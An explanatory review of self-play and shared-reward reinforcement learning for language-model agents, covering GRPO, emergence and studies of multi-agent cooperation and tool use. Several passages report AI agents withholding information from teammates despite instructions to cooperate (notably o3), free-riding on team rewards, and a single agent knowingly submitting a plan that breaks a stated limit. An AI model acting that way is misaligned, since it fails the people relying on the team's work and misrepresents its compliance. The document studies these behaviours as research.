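# Emergent tool use and cooperation in self-play among heterogeneous language-model agents

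## What do self-play, shared reward and emergence mean for language-model agents?

In self-play, a model learns by interacting with copies or other versions of itself, which may act as its opponent, its partner or the setter of its tasks. The Go programs that beat the best human players learned largely this way, and researchers now use self-play to train language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A related method trains several language models as a team and gives every member the same score as its reward. The question for both methods is whether training can produce skills, such as using tools and cooperating, that nobody wrote into the instructions or the reward.

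### Agents, tool calls and rollouts

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps, usually by calling tools and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request for an action outside the model, such as running code, searching the web or messaging another agent. The model only writes the request. A surrounding program, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, carries it out, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again.

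Suppose a model is asked how many prime numbers are below 10,000. It can guess from memory, or it can write a short program, get back the output 1229 and report that. A rollout is one complete attempt, including every output, tool call and result. The model's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its next outputs. On this question, it might write a program half the time and guess the other half. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) formalizes this. At each step the agent picks an action from the set A = A_text ∪ A_tool, so a tool call is another kind of output the model can write. Training aims to raise the expected reward at the end of the rollout.

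### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model, called the policy, by scoring its attempts at a task. A verifier (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the outputs in high-scoring attempts more probable. Nobody has to supply an example answer. The score is called the reward, and in the simplest case it is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A raw reward is a poor guide to how far to move the policy, because a success on an easy task carries little news. Training therefore works with the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than comparable rollouts. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the advantage with a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or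 GRPO. It has the model attempt the same task G times and compares the attempts with one another:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group.

If four rollouts of the prime-number task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the rollouts deviate from it by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, so their average is also 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Software that divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G, the number of rollouts, gets ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and that a small constant guards against division by zero. GRPO then assigns each rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in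 it. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep each policy update small.

Suppose the model wrote a program in rollouts 1 and 4 and guessed in the other two. The update makes writing a program more likely, although the reward contained no term for programs. If rollout 4 also included a pointless web search, the search gets +1 as well, because nothing within a single group distinguishes the useful call from the useless one. Over many tasks, useless calls should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel.

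The formula also affects which strategies can emerge. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when k of G rollouts succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G, and that this number also sets the size of the update. It is zero when all rollouts succeed or all fail, so a unanimous group produces no update. If the model succeeds with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, with the common group size of 8, this probability is about 66%. A strategy that never appears in the sampled rollouts cannot gain from the comparison.

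Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success gets an advantage of +1.73, compared with +1 for a success in the evenly split group, so GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes on hard tasks. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, hard questions with only a few correct answers count for less, and those may be the ones worth learning from.

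### Three settings

In competitive self-play, one side's gain is the other side's loss. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models on two-player zero-sum games such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a tiny card game with hidden cards. A single set of weights plays both sides, so the opponent improves along with the learner. This keeps the games from becoming too easy, but it also means that the learner must keep adapting to a changing opponent. One role may have an advantage, as the first player does in tic-tac-toe, so the method keeps a separate baseline for each role so that this advantage is not counted as skill.

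Proposer–solver self-play replaces the opponent with a proposer that writes tasks for the solver to attempt. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model plays both roles and the tasks are coding problems, which can be checked by running the code. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also covers arithmetic and algebra, where checking an answer takes about as much skill as finding it. For these tasks, the solver answers each question N times, and training treats the most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. If four attempts give 12, 12, 15 and 12, the solver's rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, whatever the true answer is. The proposer earns 1 when the answers partly agree, and 0 when they all match (too easy) or all differ (too hard). The 0 for matching answers discourages questions from which GRPO could learn nothing.

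In cooperative training on a shared reward, several agents work on one task and each receives the team's score, whatever it contributed. There is no opponent, and no proposer is needed. *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends GRPO to this case as MAGRPO, where a group consists of several attempts by the whole team. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes the method as using the same advantage for every agent's update. If a planner and a programmer make four attempts together and earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, both get an advantage of +1 for the last attempt, even if the planner wrote nothing useful in it. Working out which agent or action earned the result is called credit assignment. An agent that contributes little and still collects the full reward is free-riding, a problem that MAGRPO does not directly address, according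 to a survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

### Hide-and-seek, and Alice and Bob

An experiment without language models did much to raise the hope that tool use might emerge from self-play. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a world of walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each hider received +1 while all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them; the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for leaving the play area and received no reward for touching objects.

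At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began dragging boxes together and locking them in place as shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the area before building. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, because the simulation let an agent push itself along while gripping the box beneath it. The hiders responded by locking every box first. Each strategy changed the problem the other team had to solve, and the sequence of problems the teams created for each other is the "autocurriculum" of the title.

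The teams competed with each other, but members of the same team shared a reward, so the experiment also bears on cooperation. Hiders often carried separate boxes to the building site. During the preparation phase, teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider. Baker and colleagues interpret this as division of labour, which is fair, but each member of a three-hider team locked, on average, fewer than half as many boxes as a lone hider. This could be because the supply of boxes was limited or because hiders in teams made less effort, and we can't tell which from the totals.

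The result was also less robust than its fame suggests. Runs with small training batches never converged, and fewer stages appeared when the environment had less random variation. The trained agents did better than both comparison groups on three of five new tests in the same world, but only slightly.

Proposer–solver training comes from robotics. Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed asymmetric self-play, a game between a goal-setter and a solver, as a supplement to ordinary training. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), also at OpenAI, trained a simulated robot arm using only this method. A policy named Alice moves objects around on a table, and the resulting arrangement becomes the goal for a second policy, Bob, which starts from the original layout. Alice earns 1 point for any valid goal and 5 more if Bob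 fails to reach it. Bob earns 1 point for each object in its place and 5 more for completing the goal. After training, Bob could handle tasks it had never trained on, including stacking blocks and setting a table.

This worked because Alice has to reach her goal before she can set it, so every goal has at least one solution. That guarantee is easily lost with language models, which can write a question that has no answer or attach a wrong answer to a good one. Lili Chen and colleagues see no reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's when both start from the same model. It makes sense that their proposer earns nothing when the solver fails completely, because a proposer with Alice's reward could collect it by writing nonsense.

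### Cooperation as a decision process

Two agents might work together to repair a program, with one able to read the bug reports and the other able to run the tests. At each turn, both write a response, and the two responses together determine how the environment changes. Each agent then sees something new, and the team receives a single score. The standard model for this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because each agent chooses based only on what it has seen, and partially observable because no agent sees the full state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the current actions.

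Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the finite set of agents and S the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** contains one action from each agent.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
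- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action.
- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

For language models, an observation is the prompt an agent receives, an action is its entire response, and H is the limit on turns. Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of a response given hᵢ, the agent's own history of prompts and responses. Training looks for the policies that maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗrₜ, the discounted sum of team rewards. Since the agents write their responses separately, the probability of a joint response is a product:

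π(**a** | **h**) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The product form means that no agent can react to what another is writing within the same turn. Agents can therefore coordinate only through their histories, such as earlier messages, or through habits already trained into their policies.

Amato's count of the possible policies shows why searching through all of them is impractical. With two actions, two observations and three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories and so has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Two such agents have 128² = 16,384 joint policies, and at five steps they have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Language models have far more than two actions, so training can only sample rollouts and improve on them, with no guarantee of finding the best joint policy.

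The model assumes a fixed set of agents, so it fits poorly when a lead agent creates and dismisses helpers during the task. It also requires all agents to share one reward, which excludes a manager and workers with different rewards, as well as both forms of self-play described above. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) uses a version with a less obvious gap. It splits the state into a part that the system can access and a part hidden with the user, and defines the reward on the accessible part alone, so anything the user wants that the system cannot read has no influence on what the agents learn.

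### Four ways in which agents differ

Heterogeneous agents can differ in at least four ways. The first is in their weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. This includes agents that share a frozen base model and differ only in an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to it. Agents can also differ in the tools their harness lets them call, the role their prompt or reward assigns, or the information they receive. Agents that differ in one way need not differ in the others. For example, two copies of one model with different prompts differ only in role.

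| System | Weights | Tools or actions | Role | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek (Baker and colleagues) | Same in the main runs | Same | Hider or seeker | Each sees its own surroundings |
| Robot arm (Plappert and colleagues) | Separate | Same | Goal-setter or solver | Only Bob observes the goal |
| Self-questioning (Lili Chen and colleagues) | Same | No tool calls | Proposer or solver | Proposer gets a topic, solver a question |

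None of the three gives its agents different tools. This is a gap in the earlier work, because different tools create a need to cooperate that different roles do not. For example, an agent that cannot search has to ask one that can. Separate weights may matter less than one would expect. Baker and colleagues also trained hide-and-seek agents with separate weights and saw all six stages, though more slowly.

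### When to call a behaviour emergent

Authors use "emergent" loosely. In the strict sense, a behaviour is emergent if the agents were not instructed to do it, their training data did not include demonstrations of it, and no term in the reward function directly rewarded it.

Building shelters in hide-and-seek comes close to counting as emergent. The agents had no instructions or demonstrations, and their reward depended only on who could see whom. Baker and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on tool use, which explicitly rewarded agents for handling tools. But the designers put boxes in the world and gave each agent a one-step action for gripping an object and another for locking it, so only the use of these actions emerged.

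Bob's skills have a weaker claim to being emergent. Whenever he failed at a goal, the training procedure also had him imitate Alice's path to it, so he learned partly from demonstrations, though not human ones. In the work of Tianle Chen and colleagues, the training procedure labels what each partner did and trains part of the system to predict it. Skill at anticipating a partner is therefore a training target and cannot count as emergent. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) uses a team reward that balances quality and speed against coordination overhead. If its agents come to coordinate with less overhead, they are doing what the reward trained them to do. The same applies to tool use in systems with a separate tool-use reward, and the survey of orchestration traces lists examples of these.

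Assigned roles make emergence harder to identify. When an agent is told "you are the tester," its testing shows only that it follows prompts. Warning the programmer about a fault before running any test, without being asked, would be better evidence of emergence.

A behaviour can be emergent even when training rewards its result. In the prime-number example, the reward reinforced writing a program only because programs gave right answers. If such indirect reward ruled out emergence, nothing that reinforcement learning produces could be emergent.

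### What language models already know

Researchers can almost never show that a language model learned a behaviour without demonstrations. The hide-and-seek agents started from random weights and had never encountered a box, but a language model is trained on trillions of tokens before its first reward, including program code, manuals for software tools and long records of people working together. Nobody can search all of that text and certify that a behaviour is missing from it.

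Pretraining can give a model a head start in tool use before any reinforcement learning. In a small experiment, *DeepSeekMath* trained one 1.3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of general text and another on the same amount of code. Both were then given worked examples and asked to solve school-level word problems by writing Python. The model trained on general text solved 3.3% and the one trained on code solved 12.4%, with no reinforcement learning in either case. Pretraining seems to give a similar head start in cooperation. According to Amato, language-model agents that received the rules of the cooking game Overcooked in plain language, without training for the game, did about as well as agents trained for it.

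Prior knowledge of this kind makes the training practical. GRPO can strengthen only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, and a pretrained model occasionally calls tools and addresses partners from the start. The hiders, by contrast, needed about 25 million episodes to find a use for a box. Prior knowledge also weakens what an experiment can prove. For language models, the usable definition of emergence is the looser one, which covers any behaviour that appears or grows during training without being instructed or directly rewarded. It usually remains unclear whether training created the behaviour or drew out something the model could already do.

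Even the looser claim requires comparing the trained model with the same model before training, using the same prompt and tools, and preferably also with a control trained on a different reward. Lili Chen and colleagues ran such a control. On linear equations, self-play raised their model's accuracy from 44% to 60%, but a version rewarded for the format of its answers reached 55%, so about seven-tenths of the gain did not require a reward for agreeing on an answer. On three-digit multiplication, self-play raised accuracy from 79% to 95%, while the format reward raised it only to 83%.

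## How well do agents cooperate before any joint training?

Language models can cooperate to some extent before joint training. If two untrained agents already divide a task, a trained pair that does the same may not have learned it from joint training. Several experiments have measured this starting point with ready-made models, changing only the prompt, the tools, the information or the mix of models. Most of those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

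### One tool each

*Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player game on a two-dimensional grid. The players must make four boxes match the colours of four reference boxes, and they recolour a box by touching it with a coloured object. They can pick flowers by hand, but they need an axe or a pickaxe to collect materials such as moss or chunks of rock. One player starts with the axe and the other with the pickaxe. They cannot exchange tools, so neither can finish the task alone.

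The prompt told each agent that it was "a collaborator with another person", that it should help that person and announce its plans, and that it might be carrying tools. It did not explain which tool works on which object, or how the tools combine. The agents were therefore told to cooperate and had to work out only how to do it.

In each of 176 sessions, two copies of the same model played together with different personas and a 30-minute limit. Pairs of GLM-4.6 finished 94 of 96 sessions and pairs of MiniMax-M2 finished 52 of 54, both in about eight and a half minutes on average. Pairs of Qwen3-Coder finished only 13 of 26. In one transcript, an agent's partner asks for the other tool, so the agent tries putting its axe on the ground and then using it on the partner, but neither works. The agent says it doesn't know how to hand the axe over. Later the partner suggests using the axe on some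 moss-covered bark, and the pair eventually matches all four boxes.

Language-model judges also searched the transcripts for five behaviours, including asking for clarification, considering what the partner knows or holds, and planning around what the partner is doing. These behaviours did not track success, so counting cooperative-sounding messages is evidently a poor way to measure cooperation. Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification and planned around its partner more often than the other two models, but it forgot which tools and actions it had, and small errors threw it off course. MiniMax-M2 did the least of both. It repeated work its partner had already done and divided the labour only when it had to, yet it finished 96% of its sessions.

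The judges' agreement with the single human annotator was only fair to substantial, and the descriptions of how each model played are anecdotal. More importantly, no condition gave one agent both tools, so we can't tell how much splitting them between agents hurt performance or how well the agents overcame the split.

Longer tasks are harder. On *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of extended teamwork, the best of four models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 52% of the tasks and the weakest, DeepSeek R1-70B, completed 20%. *AgentWorld* also estimates the share of the agents' actions that contributed causally to success, which was 0.32 for Gemini and 0.125 for DeepSeek. It concludes that less than a third of even the best model's actions help, but this average counts every failed task as zero. Dividing by the success rate gives the share among successful tasks, which is about 0.62 for both models,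 so the weaker model seems to waste no more effort than the stronger one when it succeeds.

### Seven models and no roles

The task in the colour game forces some division of labour. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) removed that pressure and had seven different models plan a fictional project in a group chat, usually a food-delivery app with a €50,000 budget. The two-line system prompt gave each agent its own nickname and those of the others, but assigned no roles. The agents differed in their weights and had no tools.

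Across 208 runs in 12 conditions, two language-model judges labelled 13,786 messages for five traits: short filler, comments on the conversation itself, assigning a task to another agent, naming at least two technologies, and agreeing with an agent by name. The rates of these traits form an agent's profile, and cosine similarity compares two profiles **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

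A value of 1 means that two agents show the traits in the same proportions, even if one shows them more often. For example, an agent that assigns tasks in 40% of its messages and agrees in 20% scores 1 against an agent with rates of 20% and 10%, if neither shows any other trait.

In mixed groups the average similarity was 0.56. In uniform groups, made of eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B, it was 0.85, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Small changes to the prompt also mattered:

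| Condition | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Mixed group, neutral nicknames | 0.56 |
| No list of the other agents | 0.56 |
| No nickname for the agent itself | 0.68 (no significant difference) |
| Real model names instead of nicknames | 0.77 |
| Empty prompt | 0.89 |
| Uniform group | 0.85 |

With real names, all the agents drifted towards the same technical talk. With an empty prompt, seven different models behaved about as uniformly as eight copies of a single model, so different weights alone were not enough to produce different behaviour.

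El Kandoussi also ran the agents alone, and the share of messages showing any trait fell from 64.3% to 4.2%. He takes this as confirmation that the profiles emerge from interaction. But much of the fall follows from how the traits are defined, because an agent without partners can't assign anyone a task or agree with anyone by name. Naming technologies is a better test because an agent can do it alone, and it still fell from 39% to 4%. So working in a group does seem to elicit behaviour that the models rarely show alone.

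The mixed groups deliberately included an eighth model that did not work. Its provider had withdrawn it, so every call returned an error notice that the other agents could read. In the 21 baseline runs, the others responded to its absence 13 times. They only noted that it was missing in eight cases, took over its work in two and gave its work to another agent in three. El Kandoussi recommends that designers count on this as "a degree of built-in fault tolerance", but five cases of agents covering the missing work are weak evidence for that. The study also did not score the plans, so it is unknown whether groups with more varied behaviour produced better ones.

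### Half the information each

When agents have to agree on one decision and each knows only part of the facts, there is a right answer to compare them with. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, built 180 such tasks. In the simplest, two agents plan a dinner. Each sees about half of the ingredients in stock and how one of the two guests rates each dish. If **x** marks which dishes are on the menu, the agents are trying to solve

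maximise **c** · **x** subject to A**x** ≤ **s**

where **c** holds the guests' combined scores, A the ingredients each dish needs and **s** the stock. A standard program finds the optimum, and the team's score is its result as a percentage of that. A menu that needs more than the stock scores zero. A second version replaces the ratings with partial descriptions of the guests. In a third task, three agents divide ten jobs among themselves under limits on time, money and other resources, and only the designated leader can make the final decision.

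All the agents in a team were copies of one model, with no joint training. The comparison was a centralised baseline, a single agent that received all the information already merged and decided in one step. These are the scores without tools:

| Model | Menu, ratings: team / single | Menu, descriptions: team / single | Job allocation: team / single |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 / 96.7 | 56.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 91.7 |
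| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 / 97.4 | 78.5 / 92.5 | 53.5 / 79.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 / 95.7 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 60.1 / 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.1 / 94.6 | 28.2 / 84.6 | 49.7 / 40.5 |

GPT-4.1-mini could do the planning but failed to pool what it knew. It solved the first task almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but two copies that each had half the facts scored 12.1, mostly because their menus needed ingredients that were not in stock.

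Discussion sometimes helped. In one job-allocation task, a single agent worked out that a plan would give one worker seven hours of jobs against a limit of six, but submitted it anyway. In the team version, the overloaded worker rejected the proposal. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of splitting the information, Wang and colleagues ran teams in which every member saw everything. With GLM-4.7, such a team scored 21 points more than the single agent and 19 points more than a team with split information, so splitting the information removed most of the gain from discussion. With GPT-5.1, the fully informed team scored only 4 points more than the single agent and 15 points more than the team with split information. Part of the gain from discussion may come from extra attempts, since the teams had up to six rounds and the single agent had one.

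Tools had an uneven effect. The agents could use a calculator to check a plan and a solver to find the best plan given their beliefs about the situation. On job allocation, the tools raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 53.5 to 80.6. GPT-5.1's score went from 80.3 to 76.1, a difference within the noise, and its final decision never exactly matched the solver's last proposal, though those proposals would have scored 96.7 on average. On the menu task with ratings, GPT-5.1 followed the solver 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that agents often redid the arithmetic themselves, and did it worse. The researchers had switched off the models' internal reasoning to keep the comparison fair, which may have worsened the arithmetic. Even so, giving an agent a tool does not ensure that it will rely on the result.

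### Unwilling or unable?

A team can fail to pool its information because its members don't share it or because they don't know what to do with it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to distinguish these two causes. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information, and each task required four pieces. Any agent could request pieces from the others, and there was no penalty for sending them. The instructions were to maximise the group's revenue and to cooperate.

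Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of what perfect play achieves, o3-mini reached 50%, and o3, though more capable than o3-mini, reached only 17%. Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. They conclude that o3 withholds information although it gains nothing by doing so.

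Unwillingness to cooperate is a plausible explanation for o3, which answered only about 60% of requests in the ordinary condition. It is a less plausible explanation for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests when the agents made them, yet whose score fell from 50% to 17% when the requests were automated. The automatic system asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the number of requests may have caused the drop.

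A small bonus for each truthful piece of information sent greatly improved the performance of models that withheld information. Spelling out the procedure (request what you need, send when asked, submit at once) roughly doubled the scores of models that struggled with execution. Both changes worked without training. If training used such a bonus, the resulting sharing would not count as emergent.

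### What does a role add?

Designers of agent teams usually try to get cooperation by assigning roles. A role can be just a professional label, or it can come with a tool or expert instructions that the agent would otherwise lack. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) compared these two kinds of role while keeping the model, data and task fixed. Single agents running GPT-4o-mini wrote machine-learning programs for five datasets, and the researchers scored the programs' predictions, using F1 for the four classification datasets. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of true cases that the program finds, and it is 100 for perfect predictions.

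| What the agent received | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| "Data scientist" label | 37.3 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Expert procedure, no label | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Expert procedure and label | 66.7 | 40.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Data-profile tool, no label | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |

The label had no effect, and neither did "researcher", "data analyst" or "engineer". Asking the labelled agent to write a plan first did not help either. The expert procedure, which described how a data scientist would do the work, made a large difference on three datasets, and most of that gain appeared even without a label. The tool reported each column's type and its number of distinct and missing values. It helped on WiFi, where the agent's problem was not knowing the data, but made results on EU-IT worse.

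The size of the procedure's effect is somewhat suspect. Perfect prediction of Yelp star ratings is unusual, and the recommended workflow may have leaked information about the answers into the inputs. Each configuration ran only once, with one fairly weak model. The evidence that the labels made little difference is more convincing, because scores barely changed between labels on any of the datasets.

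An agent's role in a team can also forbid it from doing some things. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a common setup in which a planner breaks a problem down, an executor solves it, and a reviewer approves the answer or sends it back. All three agents were copies of one model, working on competition mathematics. The researchers removed all instructions about who does what and gave the agents the same prompt, which described them as three agents solving the problem together.

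The division of labour collapsed when the agents had no assigned roles. With roles, all three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles, where a cycle is one pass through the team. Without roles, they did so in at least 84.6% for each of three models. Nearly all of the change came from the planner, whose role prompt had forbidden it to calculate or answer. The prompt without roles also asked every agent for its current best answer, which inflates the figure, so Yang and colleagues base their claim on the change rather than the level.

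First answers were as accurate without the division of labour as with it for two of the models, and about 5 percentage points more accurate for the third. This makes sense because when a planner and an executor have the same weights and no tools, neither can do anything the other can't.

Roles mainly affected how well teams recovered from a wrong first answer. An evaluator that knew the solution judged each submitted answer and returned a hint if it was wrong, but a team could submit only when its third agent approved. With the model gemma-4, the team with roles corrected 22% of its wrong first answers, while the team without roles corrected 61%. The reviewer, the third agent in the team with roles, withheld approval so often that its team submitted only 1.27 answers per failed problem, compared with 3.20 for the other team, and therefore received far fewer hints. When the researchers kept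 the role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, whether or not the reviewer approved, recovery on a subset of 400 problems rose from 20% to 61%. The reviewer's power to block submissions therefore affected recovery more than its skill at reviewing did.

These results are compatible with El Kandoussi's. His agents became different without roles, but in groups that mixed seven models, and his uniform groups behaved alike, as these did. He also measured how agents talk, while Yang and colleagues measured who does the work. Together, the two studies suggest that identical copies with identical prompts do not divide labour by themselves on a task that each can do alone. If such copies took on distinct roles during training, that would be a change from the baseline.

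### What a training study has to control for

Before any joint training, agents already ask each other questions, announce plans, use tools their partner lacks, and reject plans that break their own limits. They are much less reliable at pooling scattered facts, sharing without an incentive, trusting a tool's result, and covering for a missing partner. Joint training has the most room to show an effect on these weaker skills.

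*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) shows why trained agents should be compared with an untrained baseline. Agents withheld information in 18.5% of cases before training and 18.7% after. They ignored a partner's input in 26.3% of cases before training and 22.8% after, and coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%. Training had some effect, since the trained agents shared more private information, and shared it earlier, on one of the benchmarks, but most of the coordination failures remained.

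A team's score can also rise because its members have become better at the task itself, so a training study that reports only team scores can't show whether cooperation improved. Testing each model alone with the same divided information helps separate the two. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) did this with 32 models and small mazes in *The Collaboration Gap*. Each model attempted a maze first from a complete map, then from two maps that each hid half of the squares, and finally with a copy of itself, each holding one of the two half-maps. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two maps than with one, a comparison that measures how well a model combines information. Nearly all did worse with a partner than alone with both half-maps, which isolates the effect of collaboration. In one failed attempt, two copies of grok-3 never noticed that one gave coordinates as row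 and column and the other as column and row.

The speaking order must stay fixed as well. Davidson and colleagues found that results in mixed pairs depended heavily on which model spoke first, and that a strong model could make up for a weak one by opening the conversation and then handing over to it. A trained agent that always opens could therefore make its untrained partner look cooperative.

Feedback is easier to overlook, because it often reaches agents through the same prompt that assigns their roles. Yang and colleagues tested a role-free team with and without the evaluator's verdicts and hints. With gemma-4, that team corrected 61% of its wrong answers when it received this feedback and only 5% when it didn't. The team with roles corrected 22%, so roles appeared to help only when the role-free team had no feedback. A trained team and its baseline need access to the same feedback,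 and a study should also report how often each team used it.

Finally, a fair comparison requires a good prompt for the untrained team. Adding a few lines of procedural instructions doubled some teams' scores in the information-sharing game, so a trained team that outperforms only a poorly prompted one may have learned no more than those instructions contain.

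## How can agents learn to use tools from tasks they set themselves?

Agents can learn from tasks they set themselves only if there is a way to identify usable tasks and correct answers. Since 2025, several research groups have used proposer–solver training to produce models that call tools. Their systems differ mainly in how they check answers and reward the proposer and solver.

### One full cycle

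The simplest checker is a computer that runs code. In *Absolute Zero*, every task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden from the solver. One training cycle has five steps:

1. Propose. The model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that differ from them. The first example is a program that returns its input unchanged.
2. Check validity. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise Python's output completes the task, so the model doesn't need to know the answer to its own question.
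3. Attempt. The same model, now acting as the solver, tries several times to supply the missing part.
4. Score. Python checks each attempt, and the success rate determines the proposer's reward.
5. Update. Training adjusts the one set of weights using the rewards of both roles.

Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the input is [3, 1, 3]. Python returns [1, 3]. The solver may have to predict that output, or it may be given the output and have to find an input that produces it. In the second case, the input [1, 3] is also correct, because the checker runs the program on the solver's input. In a third type of task, the solver gets some input–output pairs and has to write the program. The checker also tests the program on hidden pairs, so one that only lists the visible examples fails.

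If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise.

The proposer earns a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right. The update compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, so the solver gains no advantage from being given an easy type of task.

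A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its coding average rose from 56.6 to 61.6. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points overall, and a 14-billion-parameter one gained 13.2. The base model also mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-written mathematics problems.

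The solver in this system never calls a tool. It has to work out by reasoning what a program would do, and Python only checks the result. When the solver wrote programs, it often added comments that set out a step-by-step plan, although training did not reward this. Programmers commonly write such comments, so training probably brought out a habit the model already had.

### Letting the solver run code

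In *Agent0*, Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a base model and trained one as the proposer and the other as the solver. They gave the solver a Python tool, so it can run code and read the output or error message several times before it answers.

The tasks are competition-style mathematics questions, so no program output provides the right answer. As in the self-questioning method, the most common answer, here from ten attempts, becomes the pseudo-label, and the solver earns reward for matching it. The system keeps a question if between 30% and 80% of the attempts agree. Agreement among attempts is a much weaker check than running a program. One sample question from the third round refers to two diametrically opposite points among those dividing a circle into 2,023 equal arcs, but no two of these points are opposite because the number of arcs is odd.

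The proposer's reward combines several terms:

R = R_format × max(0, λ_unc R_unc + λ_tool R_tool − R_rep)

R_format is zero if the question is badly formatted. R_unc equals 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, so it is highest when half the attempts give that answer. R_tool grows with the number of tool calls the solver makes, up to four. R_rep penalises questions that resemble others in the batch. The two λs are weights. The solver's training makes smaller updates on questions with little agreement, because their pseudo-labels are less reliable.

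Over three rounds with Qwen3-8B, the average number of tool calls per task rose from 1.65 to 2.60. The tasks also became harder. The first-round solver passed 64% of the first round's tasks and 51% of the third's. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 49.2 without Python and 53.2 with it, and the trained model averaged 58.2, so access to the tool accounts for four of the nine points gained.

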